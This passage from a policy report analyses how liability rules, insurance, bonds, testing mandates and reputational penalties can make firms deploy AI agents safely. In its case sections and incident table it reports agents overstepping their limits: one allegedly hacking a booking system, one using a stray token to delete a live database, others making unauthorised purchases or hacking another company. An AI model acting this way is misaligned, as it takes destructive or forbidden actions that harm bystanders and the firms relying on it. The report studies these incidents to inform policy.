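Making either the developer or the operator liable weakens the other's incentive to be careful. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models this with an operator who is an expert, such as a doctor, and buys an AI system that recommends either a risky treatment or a safe one. When the AI recommends the risky treatment, the operator can pay to check whether it is hallucinating, though checks miss some hallucinations. The developer can pay to make the AI more accurate, but buyers cannot see whether it has done so.

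If the operator, here a doctor, is liable, she pays for all the harm from a bad decision and so checks exactly when checking is worthwhile. But the developer invests nothing in accuracy, because it owes no damages and buyers won't pay more for an improvement they cannot see. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy to reduce the damages it will owe, but the doctor has less reason to check because the developer pays for mistakes.

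Operator liability thus gives up the developer's investment in exchange for better checking. It can be better only if it leads operators to check the AI, so it has no advantage when checking is too expensive or unreliable, or when the AI is already so accurate that it isn't worth checking. Doctors who don't pay for mistakes might also choose the risky treatment too often, but a liable developer that expects this can set the price so high that they don't buy the AI.

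In the numerical example that De Chiara and colleagues plot, their formulas imply that operator liability is better when the AI starts out reliable between about 14% and 65% of the time. (The rest of the time, its recommendation is no better than a coin toss.) Above 65%, developer liability is better, even though a liable doctor would still check the AI's recommendations up to about 89%. The best rule can therefore change as AI improves.

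The result depends on buyers being unable to observe the system's accuracy. If they could, operator liability would give both sides the right incentives, because the developer could charge more for a more accurate system. A travel company that runs thousands of old requests through each new model can observe much of its accuracy, but a small business that buys a finished agent usually can't, since few developers publish the results of their safety tests. Even when buyers can observe accuracy, the developer may have too little incentive to improve it if it has to share the gain with them, as in Tsoy's model.

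A court could also hold the developer liable only if the operator checked the AI's work. De Chiara and colleagues find that this rule leads to too much checking, some of it done only to pass on liability. Unless courts can tell the difference, the operator could also pass on liability by having an employee click "approve" without reading. Dividing the damages between the developer and the operator gives each part of the right incentive.

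Full liability would lead the travel company to monitor more, but only selectively. The company currently saves money by having a person review a booking if the chance of an error is above about 2.5%. If each error cost the company $100, that threshold would fall to about 1%. The average booking's chance of an error would still be well below that, so the company would let the agent handle most bookings alone.

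### The case that existing law is enough

Herbosch argues that the developer is usually the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent harm most cheaply, because it chooses the training data, design and safeguards. Users should be liable when they understand the risk and take it anyway, such as when a doctor treats a patient solely on a chatbot's advice. This argument fits De Chiara and colleagues' finding about accurate AI, but it fits the travel company less well, because the company, not the developer, decides whether its agent can spend $2,000 without approval.

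*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) concludes that AI agents call for targeted changes to negligence and product liability law, not a new system. US law generally holds a manufacturer strictly liable if a product departs from its intended design (a manufacturing defect). If the design itself is at fault, liability generally depends on whether a safer design was reasonably available. Most harmful AI outputs come from training, which courts would usually treat as design. One of Herbosch's changes would instead treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, making developers strictly liable for the harm it causes. But courts would still have to decide which data were inadequate, which is not much easier than deciding what care was reasonable.

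*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) explains that a firm deploying an agent can already be liable for choosing it carelessly or failing to supervise it. A court might also treat the agent like an employee and hold the firm liable for whatever the agent does within its job, even if the firm was careful. This would work much like strict liability. The paper recommends that providers and users divide the risk by contract, but notes that courts and legislators first have to clarify who is liable by default.

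Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Reasonable care would not prevent the travel company's last 3,162 errors, for example, because preventing them would cost more than they cost everyone combined. If these are only booking errors, it may be acceptable for outsiders to bear them. Negligence is harder to defend for an agent that could break into other companies' systems. The best way to reduce that danger may be to use the agent less, and only strict liability gives a careful firm a reason to do so.

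US courts usually reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that requiring the activity to be uncommon is a mistake. If courts keep this requirement, they will become less likely to apply strict liability to agents as more companies use them, even though the total harm may be growing.

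### Chatbot cases and agent cases

The best-known ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerns a chatbot that wrongly told Jake Moffatt he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled. A tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt did not have to check its answer against the rest of the website. It awarded him about C$650 plus interest and fees, according to Business Law Today. The tribunal also rejected Air Canada's argument comparing the chatbot to an agent, servant or representative, Pinsent Masons reports.

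The ruling gives companies little idea of how much care is enough. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) criticizes its limited explanation of why the airline was negligent, though Air Canada had given the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The decision also came from a tribunal, not a court, and binds only the parties to the case.

A German court went further in June 2026 and held Google liable for its AI search summaries. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court rejected the defense that users can check the answers themselves and described the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. Both rulings weaken the excuse that people should know better than to trust AI, but both involved software that produced only text.

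The law on actions is less settled. Sookman describes an older US case in which a court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued, which suggests that a travel company must honor a ticket its agent sells at the wrong price. That principle helps people who made a contract with the company. It does little for bystanders, who appear in several of the recent incidents:

| Incident | What the agent did | Who else could lose |
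|---|---|---|
| Fitness class in Australia | Allegedly hacked a booking system to get its user into a full class | The person who lost the place |
| Perplexity's Comet | Allegedly made unauthorized purchases on Amazon | Amazon, which sued |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleted the company's live database | Car rental firms that use its software |

The loss in the Australian incident that Axios describes was almost certainly too small to justify a lawsuit. Goryachev reported in August 2026 that courts were still deciding how far an agent like Comet may go before someone else becomes liable.

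*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a Cursor coding agent at PocketOS, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, found a password-like token in an unrelated file and used it to delete data. A court could consider the conduct of at least four companies: PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic and the cloud provider. None could easily blame the agent alone. Brinsa also reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat agents as independent actors.

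### New laws and government lawsuits

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. Victims must prove that the product was defective, but not that the producer was at fault. Courts can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove.

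The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses. A traveler whose agent booked the wrong week would therefore usually need another legal basis for a claim. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have eased the burden of proof for a broader range of harm, but the EU withdrew it.

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe. But experts warn that existing law may not cover agents that go rogue. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want to make developers and users of advanced AI civilly and criminally liable for its misuse.

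On October 14, 2026, without waiting for Congress, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in separate state courts. Most of the allegations concern ChatGPT. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe even though it gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

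The suits also cite the OpenAI agents that hacked into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. In Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), OpenAI responds that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and that its review of misaligned models has found nothing close to the July incident.

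The states rely mainly on consumer protection law, which forbids companies to mislead customers. This avoids some of the problems of individual claims, since a state can sue over thousands of small losses at once. The sums can also be large. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over the harm its social networks did to teenagers, which ended claims by nearly every state. But a company can reduce the risk of a deception claim either by making its product safer or by promising less. And a company hacked by an agent was usually not a customer that relied on those promises.

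### Does liability make companies safer?

Some of the best evidence that liability improves safety comes from workers' compensation, under which US employers pay for workplace injuries without the worker having to prove fault. Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, compared workplace death rates with the benefits available to injured workers. Higher benefits raise employers' insurance premiums, which can encourage safety, but they could also make workers less careful. The effect on employers was at least as strong as the effect on workers. The estimates imply that without workers' compensation, the rate of fatal injuries would rise by more than 20%.

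This fits Caskey and Ozel's finding on injuries and insurance costs. But workers' compensation avoids most of the problems that keep people harmed by AI agents from recovering damages. Injured workers know they are injured, and they don't need to show that their employer was careless.

Product liability has a weaker record. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, review studies of several widely sold products and find no measurable improvement in safety from product liability. For makers of small aircraft, spending on liability and legal defense grew about ninefold from the 1970s to the 1980s, but no decline in the rate of fatal accidents could be linked to it. Another study found that expanding liability had no effect on accident rates in general. Its data included many accidents unrelated to defective products, so it could have missed a small improvement.

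Polinsky and Shavell explain these results by noting that customers and regulators had often already made the products safer. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* is more mixed. It finds that liability sometimes encourages new safety measures, but warns that a bias in the courts against unfamiliar risks would discourage new products even when they are safer than old ones. This could apply to an agent that makes fewer mistakes than human staff but different ones.

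Legal costs are the stronger objection for small errors. Polinsky and Shavell report that legal expenses exceed one dollar for every dollar that victims of product accidents receive. With full recovery under strict liability, the travel company would pay outsiders $189,737 a year. Legal expenses of one dollar per dollar paid would add another $189,737, while the improvement in safety would save society only about $67,500. Ignoring any value of compensation itself, liability would be worthwhile only if legal expenses stayed below about 36 cents per dollar paid.

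A simple claims form with automatic refunds might achieve that. A negligence rule could also be cheaper, because a company that takes reasonable care owes no damages, though it may still have to defend itself in court.

The doubts about product liability apply only partly to agents. Regulators set detailed safety standards for cars, drugs and aircraft, and accidents with these products attract attention. Most agents face no comparable rules, and many of their errors go unnoticed. Polinsky and Shavell also think the case for liability is stronger when a firm harms strangers. If an agent hacks a company that has never dealt with its deployer, that company cannot take its business elsewhere, and a claim for damages may be its only way to make the deployer pay.

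## Harms larger than a firm can pay, and insurance

A court can order a firm to pay for all the harm its agent does, but it cannot collect more than the firm has. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages.

Suppose a software company with $10 million in assets runs an agent that can access its customers' systems. The agent might wreck those systems and cause $100 million of harm. If the company spends z dollars a year on safety, the chance of this accident in any year is 0.01/(1 + z/100,000), which is 1% with no spending and 0.5% with $100,000.

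If the company had to pay in full, it would expect to lose $1,000,000 a year without safety spending, and it would do best to spend $216,228 a year on safety. But it can lose only its $10 million, so it expects to lose only $100,000 a year without that spending. The first dollar spent on safety would save it one dollar, and every later dollar would save less, so it spends nothing.

| Company's assets | Its expected yearly loss with no safety spending | Safety spending | Yearly chance of the accident |
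|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $100,000 | $0 | 1.00% |
| $20 million | $200,000 | $41,421 | 0.71% |
| $40 million | $400,000 | $100,000 | 0.50% |
| $100 million | $1,000,000 | $216,228 | 0.32% |

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) proves the general result that, under strict liability, a firm with few enough assets takes no care, and above that level care increases with assets. A negligence rule can preserve more of the incentive to take care, as it can when few victims claim. If a careless firm had to pay for the whole accident, any firm with more than $25 million in assets would spend the full $216,228 on care.

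The software company also has too little reason to stop using the agent. If the agent earns $150,000 a year, the company will keep using it, even though outsiders can expect to lose $900,000 a year that nobody will repay. The company would not choose to buy insurance either, because a fair premium for $100 million of cover would be $1 million a year, and $900,000 of that would cover damages the company could never have paid.

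### Pollution and abandoned oil wells

A large company can get similar protection by putting a dangerous business into a subsidiary, since US law generally shields parent companies from their subsidiaries' debts. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court narrowed the conditions under which a parent had to clean up the toxic sites of an insolvent subsidiary. The ruling changed the law only in regions where courts had held parents liable for merely having the ability to control the subsidiary, because courts in other regions already used a narrower rule.

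*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) used data on 6,953 parent companies to compare plants in regions where parents had gained liability protection with plants in other regions. Over the next five years, the plants with protected parents increased their toxic emissions to land by about 5% to 9% relative to the others. They also made 15% to 17% fewer production changes to reduce pollution. Output and employment did not measurably change, so the extra pollution probably came from less care rather than more production.

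The effect was concentrated in less solvent subsidiaries, as Shavell's theory predicts. The average effect was modest, but a parent's liability matters only if the subsidiary can't pay, and most subsidiaries can.

A 2008 ruling, by contrast, made it harder for some bankrupt firms to escape cleanup costs, which left less money for their creditors. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) finds that affected firms near bankruptcy then paid more for loans and polluted less.

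The most useful evidence for AI agents comes from a 2001 Texas law that required all oil and gas producers to post a bond, a guarantor's promise to pay for environmental damage if the producer doesn't. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that guarantors set their prices based on a producer's finances and safety record. Starting in March 2002, each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual license. The state had assigned the renewal months, so producers could not choose when to comply.

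Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this timing to measure the effects. The table gives estimates from Boomhower's online appendix.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Share of producers leaving the industry in the first year | Up 5 to 7 percentage points, from roughly 10% |
| Wells abandoned per lease by departing producers | Down 65% |
| Violations of water protection rules per lease | Down about 24% |
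| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas) per active rig | Down 69%, or 51% when compared with Louisiana |

The evidence on departures is the strongest because it uses the assigned renewal dates. The figures for violations and blowouts compare the years before and after the law passed, so something else could have contributed to the change. The comparison with Louisiana makes a nationwide cause less likely.

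Much of the improvement came from changes in which firms were drilling. By one estimate, 28% of the smallest fifth of producers left in the first year, compared with 7% of the largest fifth. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. A similar bond requirement for AI agents might work mainly by moving dangerous uses to firms that can pay for accidents. It would also push out some small firms worth keeping, because the guarantor's costs raise the price of a bond above the damage the firm is expected to cause.

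### What insurance can change

Suppose the law made the software company insure the full $100 million. If the insurer inspects the company's controls and charges the expected loss, each dollar of safety spending lowers the premium by as much as it lowers the expected harm. The company would spend $216,228 on safety and pay a premium of $316,228. It would keep the agent only if the agent earned more than the sum of these costs, which is the right test for society too.

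If the insurer can't observe the controls, the premium is the same whatever the company does, so the company spends nothing on safety. Without insurance, a company with $10 million would also have spent nothing, but a company with $40 million would have spent $100,000. Economists call this reduction in care moral hazard.

Shavell expects insurers to find equipment easier to check than behavior. An insurer can confirm that an agent has a spending cap or no access to the live database. It has more trouble confirming that reviewers read what they approve, although an auditor could plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

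Partial cover only partly corrects the underinvestment. If the company had to buy $10 million of cover, priced according to its controls, it and its insurer would together lose $20 million in an accident, and the company would spend $41,421 on safety. It would not buy this policy by choice, because a $100 million accident would bankrupt it with or without the policy.

The risk is also hard to price. An insurer with 100 customers like this one would see about one accident a year. After three years and three accidents, each customer's true yearly risk could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%, and by then the customers may have replaced their AI models.

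Insurers also depend on their customers' accidents happening at different times. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) warns that one model's failure could harm many applications. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer will receive more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500, so $20 million is almost always enough. If all the companies use the same model and a fault would hit them all at once, claims still average $10 million a year, but the insurer needs $1 billion to pay them when the fault occurs.

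### Has cyber insurance improved security?

Insurance can make firms safer, as the fall in workplace deaths under workers' compensation suggests. Injuries are common enough for insurers to judge many employers by their safety records. Cyberattacks are a closer comparison for AI agents, but the evidence on whether cyber insurance makes firms safer is less encouraging.

In *Ahead of the Breach*, Oyima-Antseleve (2023) analyzed security ratings and financial accounts of large US companies and found that insured companies did not significantly increase their technology spending when their cyber risk was higher. Among companies that spent relatively little, those without insurance did increase their spending significantly. Insured companies also tended to be riskier. Oyima-Antseleve concludes that companies buy insurance instead of better defenses.

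This is weak evidence of moral hazard. Companies rarely report technology spending separately, so the study used overheads and research budgets, which include much else. Companies that know they are at risk may also be more likely to buy insurance, which would make insured companies look worse even if insurance changed nothing. Still, the results don't support the hope that insurers push their customers to spend more.

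Insurance can also weaken protection that benefits others. *Interdependent Risk and Cyber Security* (Shim, 2010) models attacks such as viruses, which spread from one firm to the next. Firms already spend too little on stopping them, and in the model insurance makes this worse. When firms can divert attacks to others, they spend too much on protection, and insurance partly corrects this. Shim could test only some of the predictions with survey data from Korean firms.

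A company's insurer may also refuse to pay. After the NotPetya cyberattack, Merck claimed $1.4 billion, and its insurers denied the claim on the ground that the attack was an act of war. A New Jersey court sided with Merck, Oyima-Antseleve reports.

### Insurers exclude AI

Similar disputes over AI are likely, because insurers are adding AI exclusions to ordinary business policies. ISO, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, has an exclusion for generative AI. By September, it was already on thousands of general liability policies, which cover injuries and damage to others (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are also spreading through professional liability policies, and that most customers haven't checked their cover.

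Replacement cover is scarce. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes (2026) found no replacement among "admitted" products, those sold by insurers licensed in the customer's state. Policies without an exclusion may also leave it unclear whether they cover harm caused by agents, since insurers did not write them with agents in mind. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over the new exclusions. For example, if the travel company's agent booked a hotel with a faulty balcony and a guest fell, the insurer might argue that the injury arose from AI.

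Exclusions could make some companies more careful. If a company with $40 million in assets loses insurance that was priced without regard to its controls, it has a reason to start spending $100,000 a year on safety. The company with $10 million still spends nothing, and its victims lose the insurance money that might have compensated them. A company that doesn't know it has lost its cover may be uninsured and still take no more care. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that many companies are in this position, according to Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risks.

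Hinton also reports that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company gains if insurers distrust their existing checks, but the figure is plausible for everyday errors, since a firewall cannot stop an agent from booking the wrong week. An insurer that reused its cyber questionnaire for agents could therefore reward firms for spending on the wrong controls.

Some new insurers plan to monitor their customers' agents. Harbor, a San Francisco startup, wants to monitor every agent a customer runs, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). This monitoring would reduce moral hazard because the insurer could see how much care the customer takes. But Harbor's latest funding round raised only $10 million, so unless larger insurers back it, Harbor could not pay for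 a $100 million accident either.

### Compulsory insurance

The software company won't buy insurance voluntarily, so one remedy is to require it to. Weil and colleagues recommend compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI. Several of them work for a Japanese insurance group, which could gain business from such a rule.

Governments could instead require firms to hold a minimum level of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance is better if insurers can observe how careful firms are. If they can't, an asset requirement may be better because it doesn't make the firms that meet it less careful.

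Both rules can exclude firms that should operate. An agent that earns $600,000 a year is worth running if its safety costs and remaining harm total $532,456, but few small firms could show $100 million in assets. The best requirement can therefore be lower than the full harm. Compulsory insurance amounts to a ban if no insurer offers the required cover.

### Punitive damages for near misses

For catastrophic risks that nobody can insure, Weil and colleagues propose expanding punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation for the victim's loss. When a small accident reveals a risk of disaster, a court could then charge the firm for that risk while the firm can still pay.

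Suppose the software company has ten minor accidents for every $100 million accident, all with the same cause, and that safety spending reduces both kinds equally. With no safety spending, the company has a 10% chance of a minor accident each year. Punitive damages of $9 million per minor accident, which the company could afford, would add $900,000 to its expected yearly cost. Together with the $100,000 it already expects to lose, that equals the full expected yearly harm from the large accident.

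If there were only one minor accident for every disaster, the damages would have to be $90 million, which the company could not pay. The method therefore works only if minor accidents are much more common than disasters. The main objection is that a court would have to estimate the probability and size of a disaster that never happened. If it overestimated them tenfold, one minor accident could bankrupt a careful company. Large penalties also give companies a reason to hide minor accidents.

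### Shared liability among developers

The largest developers can pay for much bigger accidents than smaller firms can, but not for every accident their models could cause. Friedman (2025) proposes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that if one of them causes a catastrophe it can't pay for, the others should cover the rest. The proposal is based on the US system in which surviving insurers help pay the claims of a failed insurer.

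Suppose five equally risky developers have $100 billion each, and one causes $400 billion of harm. It would pay $100 billion, and the other four would split the remaining $300 billion, paying $75 billion each. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. If an AI system caused that much harm, the five developers could pay only about 3% of it, even if they pooled all their money.

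Making developers share liability could create moral hazard, since each might take more risks if its rivals had to help pay for the harm it caused. Friedman answers that rivals could be required to pay only after the responsible developer had lost everything. That developer's incentive to be careful would then be no weaker than it is now.

It would be no stronger either, so any improvement has to come from pressure by rivals. Friedman expects them to monitor each other, share safety tools and agree on common standards, which would also help slow the race between them. But a firm that pays to monitor a reckless competitor would gain only a quarter of what all four rivals save, because each bears only a quarter of the shared bill. Competitors also have reasons to keep their models secret from each other.

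Friedman would charge riskier developers more, using measures such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI. These mostly measure how large a developer is, so a careful developer would owe the same share as a careless one of the same size. To reward care, the formula would need a direct measure of safety.

### Required testing before release

Damages can also fail to deter carelessness when a developer has enough money to pay them but underestimates the danger. If it believes the annual chance of a $100 million accident is 0.1% when it is really 1%, it expects to pay $100,000 a year, so it will be as careless as the company with $10 million in assets.

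Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study this problem with a model in which the developer is more optimistic than society. Charging the developer for the harm it causes doesn't work, because the developer decides whether to release its system based on the harm it expects. The paper proposes that a regulator either approve the system at once or require a test with a set number of users, then use the results to allow full release or withdraw the system. Financial regulators and pilot programs for self-driving cars already use similar tests.

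The argument rests on differing beliefs rather than limited assets, but required testing would also restrain a judgment-proof firm because it applies before any harm occurs. The main objection is that the regulator must judge the risk well. The model uses society's estimate of the risk to define the right decision, but if the developer's optimism is justified, the rule needlessly delays a useful product. As under negligence, a firm that complies may still use its agent too widely.

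Trials with ordinary users are also unlikely to reveal rare disasters. If the software company tried its agent on a tenth of its customers for a month, and the risk rose in proportion to use, the $100 million accident would have about a 1 in 12,000 chance of happening during the trial. The company would learn more by paying experts to try to make the agent fail, which Guerreiro and colleagues also count as testing.

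## Reputation and the reaction of customers and investors

A company can lose business over a failure even if no court makes it pay. The travel company's $40 loss per error already includes $20 in profit lost when customers book elsewhere. If those customers stayed, its best safety budget would be less than half as large.

### When customers can punish a company

Customers can punish a company for a failure only if they learn of it, can trace it to the company and can switch to a competitor. A traveler whose AI agent booked a hotel for the wrong week usually meets all three conditions, but one whose agent overlooked a cheaper flight may never learn of the mistake. If an agent damages a website, the site's owner may not know whose agent it was, since few agents sign their requests, and may not be a customer of the company responsible.

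Losing the customers harmed by errors is not enough to bring the travel company to its social optimum of $216,228. Each error would have to cost the company another $60. If a lost customer costs it $20 in profit, each error would have to drive away three people besides the victim. A widely read review could do that, but most wrong bookings never lead to one.

Karpoff, Lott and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, give the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. Fishermen downstream lose money, but they aren't the company's customers, and the dumping doesn't make the product worse for those who are. Some economists reply that customers may still object to pollution on principle, or may suspect that a company that falsifies its pollution records also skimps on product quality.

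### How an event study works

Share prices offer a way to test this, because investors should pay less for a company that they expect to lose customers. An event study measures how far a share price moves around a piece of news, beyond what the market's movement would explain. The abnormal return on a given day is

AR = R − α − β·R_m,

where R is the return on the company's shares and R_m the return on the market. Researchers estimate α (the share's usual daily drift) and β (how strongly it moves with the market) from earlier prices, often about a year of them. They then add up the abnormal returns over a few days around the news.

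Suppose the travel company is worth $200 million on the stock market, its α is zero and its β is 1.2. On the day the press reports that its customer database has leaked, the market rises 0.5% and the company's shares fall 1.9%. The shares would normally have risen 0.6%, so the abnormal return is −2.5%, or a loss of $5 million. If investors expect fines and compensation of $2 million, researchers call the other $3 million the reputational loss. The $3 million also includes other costs, such as repairs, and any error in estimating the fines and compensation.

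A single event is weak evidence of how investors react. If a company's shares typically move 2% a day independently of the market, they will typically move about 3.5% over three days even without important news. Researchers need roughly 50 events to distinguish an average fall of 1% from this ordinary movement.

### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

Most companies accused of wrongdoing face a series of announcements over several years, which makes it hard to separate the effect of expected fines on their share price from the effect of lost reputation. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided this problem by studying UK cases from 2001 to 2011, when regulators normally made a case public only after they had finished investigating and set the penalty. Private lawsuits over these cases were also very rare. The researchers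 excluded cases in which news had leaked or something else could have moved the shares, which left 40.

| | Customers or investors harmed | Outsiders harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 26 | 14 |
| Average fine, share of company's value | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Average compensation, share of company's value | 0.18% | 0% |
| Abnormal return over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |

The first group includes companies that sold unsuitable financial products. Fines and compensation explain only about 0.3 percentage points of this group's loss. The second group includes companies that failed to guard against money laundering, and its small gain is not statistically significant.

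Armour and colleagues report that reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines. If compensation is added to the fines, their averages imply a ratio of about five and a half. The result for outsiders is imprecise because it rests on only 14 cases, and an average fall of almost 2% is consistent with the data. The difference between the two groups is still statistically significant.

Older American studies fit the same pattern. Karpoff and Lott found in 1993 that lost reputation made up over 90% of the penalty for companies that defrauded the parties they dealt with. *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* examines companies that misled investors about their accounts and attributes about two-thirds of their fall in value to lost reputation. That loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties. Studies cited by Karpoff, Lott and Rankine found that product recalls and false advertising also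 led to reputational losses.

The main evidence on what happens when a firm harms outsiders comes from pollution. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that violators lost significant market value, but that the losses were about as large as the legal penalties. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and shares fell an average of 1.69% when the press first reported an allegation.

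Legal penalties averaged 2.26% of a violator's market value in the 148 cases with penalty data. This exceeds the average fall in share value, which Mirova puts at 0.62%, so on average there is no remaining loss to attribute to reputation. Without the cases that first became public at settlement, reputation accounts for about a fifth of the loss, but that share is not statistically different from zero. Companies that later paid larger fines or damages lost more share value, but the type of harm made no measurable difference.

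*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the study with newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty on average. Share prices fell less than in the earlier study, even though customers and investors may have come to care more about pollution since 2000.

If reputation does little to protect outsiders, the law has to do more. Armour and his co-authors argue in a VoxEU column that regulators should therefore impose much greater penalties when the victims are outsiders. In their sample, companies that harmed outsiders paid a total of 0.19% of their value, compared with 0.31% for the other companies.

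### Data breaches

Data breaches are the closest well-documented parallel to AI agent failures, since both are software failures that can hurt customers without their noticing. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, studied attacks on listed companies between 2005 and 2014. Shares fell an average of 0.76% over three days, or $439 million per attack. The fall was statistically significant only when the attackers took financial information or social security numbers, in which case it averaged 1.12%.

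Sales growth also slowed for three years after such attacks, especially at large companies and retailers. Boards responded by cutting the chief executive's bonus as a share of total pay, which gives managers a personal reason to prevent the next attack.

Richardson, Smith and Watson studied 827 breaches at 417 companies and found little lasting damage to the companies. *To Catch a Breach* (Adkison, 2020) reports that shares in breached companies had caught up with those of similar companies by the 12th day after disclosure. Equifax was an exception, losing nearly 36% of its value after thieves took data on 148 million people.

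Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, found that share prices fell by an average of 0.89% after incidents between 2012 and 2022, close to the figure in the Kamiya study. But the fall was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the higher volatility of share prices around such news and for the tendency of breached companies' shares to move together, which means that each event adds less information. If 100 companies disclosed breaches on the same day and their abnormal returns had a correlation of only 0.04, they would provide about as much information as 20 unrelated companies.

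The corrections show that earlier studies overstated the certainty of their results, not that breaches are harmless. Breaches that exposed data still stood out, with an average loss of 1.3%, and health-sector companies lost 5.21%.

The studies also cover different kinds of breaches. Kamiya and colleagues included only attacks from outside, whereas Richardson and colleagues also included breaches by insiders. A sample with more minor breaches will show a smaller average fall in share price.

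Long-run effects are even harder to measure. Celeny and colleagues cite a study that found returns 3.5% lower over the year after a breach. This seems to contradict Richardson's finding, but the two results could easily differ by chance. If share prices move 2% a day for reasons unrelated to the breach, even a comparison of 827 pairs of breached and similar companies would have a margin of error of about three percentage points after a year.

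The direct costs of a cyber incident are usually small. In a 2016 analysis of more than 12,000 incidents, summarized by Celeny and colleagues, Romanosky found an average cost of $6 million but a median of only $170,000, about what a typical firm spends on computer security in a year. This suggests that firms may be right to spend modestly, but only in the sense of what is best for the firm, because the figures count only the breached firm's own costs.

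Overall, breached companies seem to lose less than the firms in the UK study that harmed customers or investors, probably partly because the harm from a breach is harder to trace. A bank's customers know who sold them a bad investment, but someone whose card number is stolen often can't tell which shop leaked it. Similarly, customers can trace a wrong booking to an AI agent more easily than they can trace a leak of their personal data.

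### Failures that nobody reports

Event studies cover only failures that became public, and Richardson and his co-authors write that many breaches are never detected or disclosed. Adkison reports that the market reacted to the disclosure of a breach, not to the breach itself, which gives companies a reason to keep quiet.

Public records of AI failures have gaps too. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) used financial regulators' websites to identify 20 trading errors by AI-driven systems. None of them appeared in any of four well-known databases of AI incidents.

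Companies rarely report their own AI incidents. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents to companies' mandatory filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. In half of the cases, the filings before and after the incident did not mention the type of risk involved.

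In the filings, companies mentioned the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. US companies must disclose risks that would matter to a reasonable investor, so this pattern suggests that they don't expect harms to society to cost them much. But a company might also leave out a risk that does cost it money, so the pattern isn't proof.

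Companies had already disclosed the relevant risk in 58% of the incidents where they provided the AI system, but in 24% of those where they only deployed it. Disclosure is improving, though. The share of incidents involving a type of risk they never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

Since 2023, the SEC has required companies to report important cyber incidents within four days. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same requirement for AI incidents, including errors that require a company to compensate or assist many customers. Such a rule could make reputation a stronger incentive for safety when the victims are customers. It would do less for outsiders, since investors in the UK cases knew exactly what had happened and still didn't mark the shares down.

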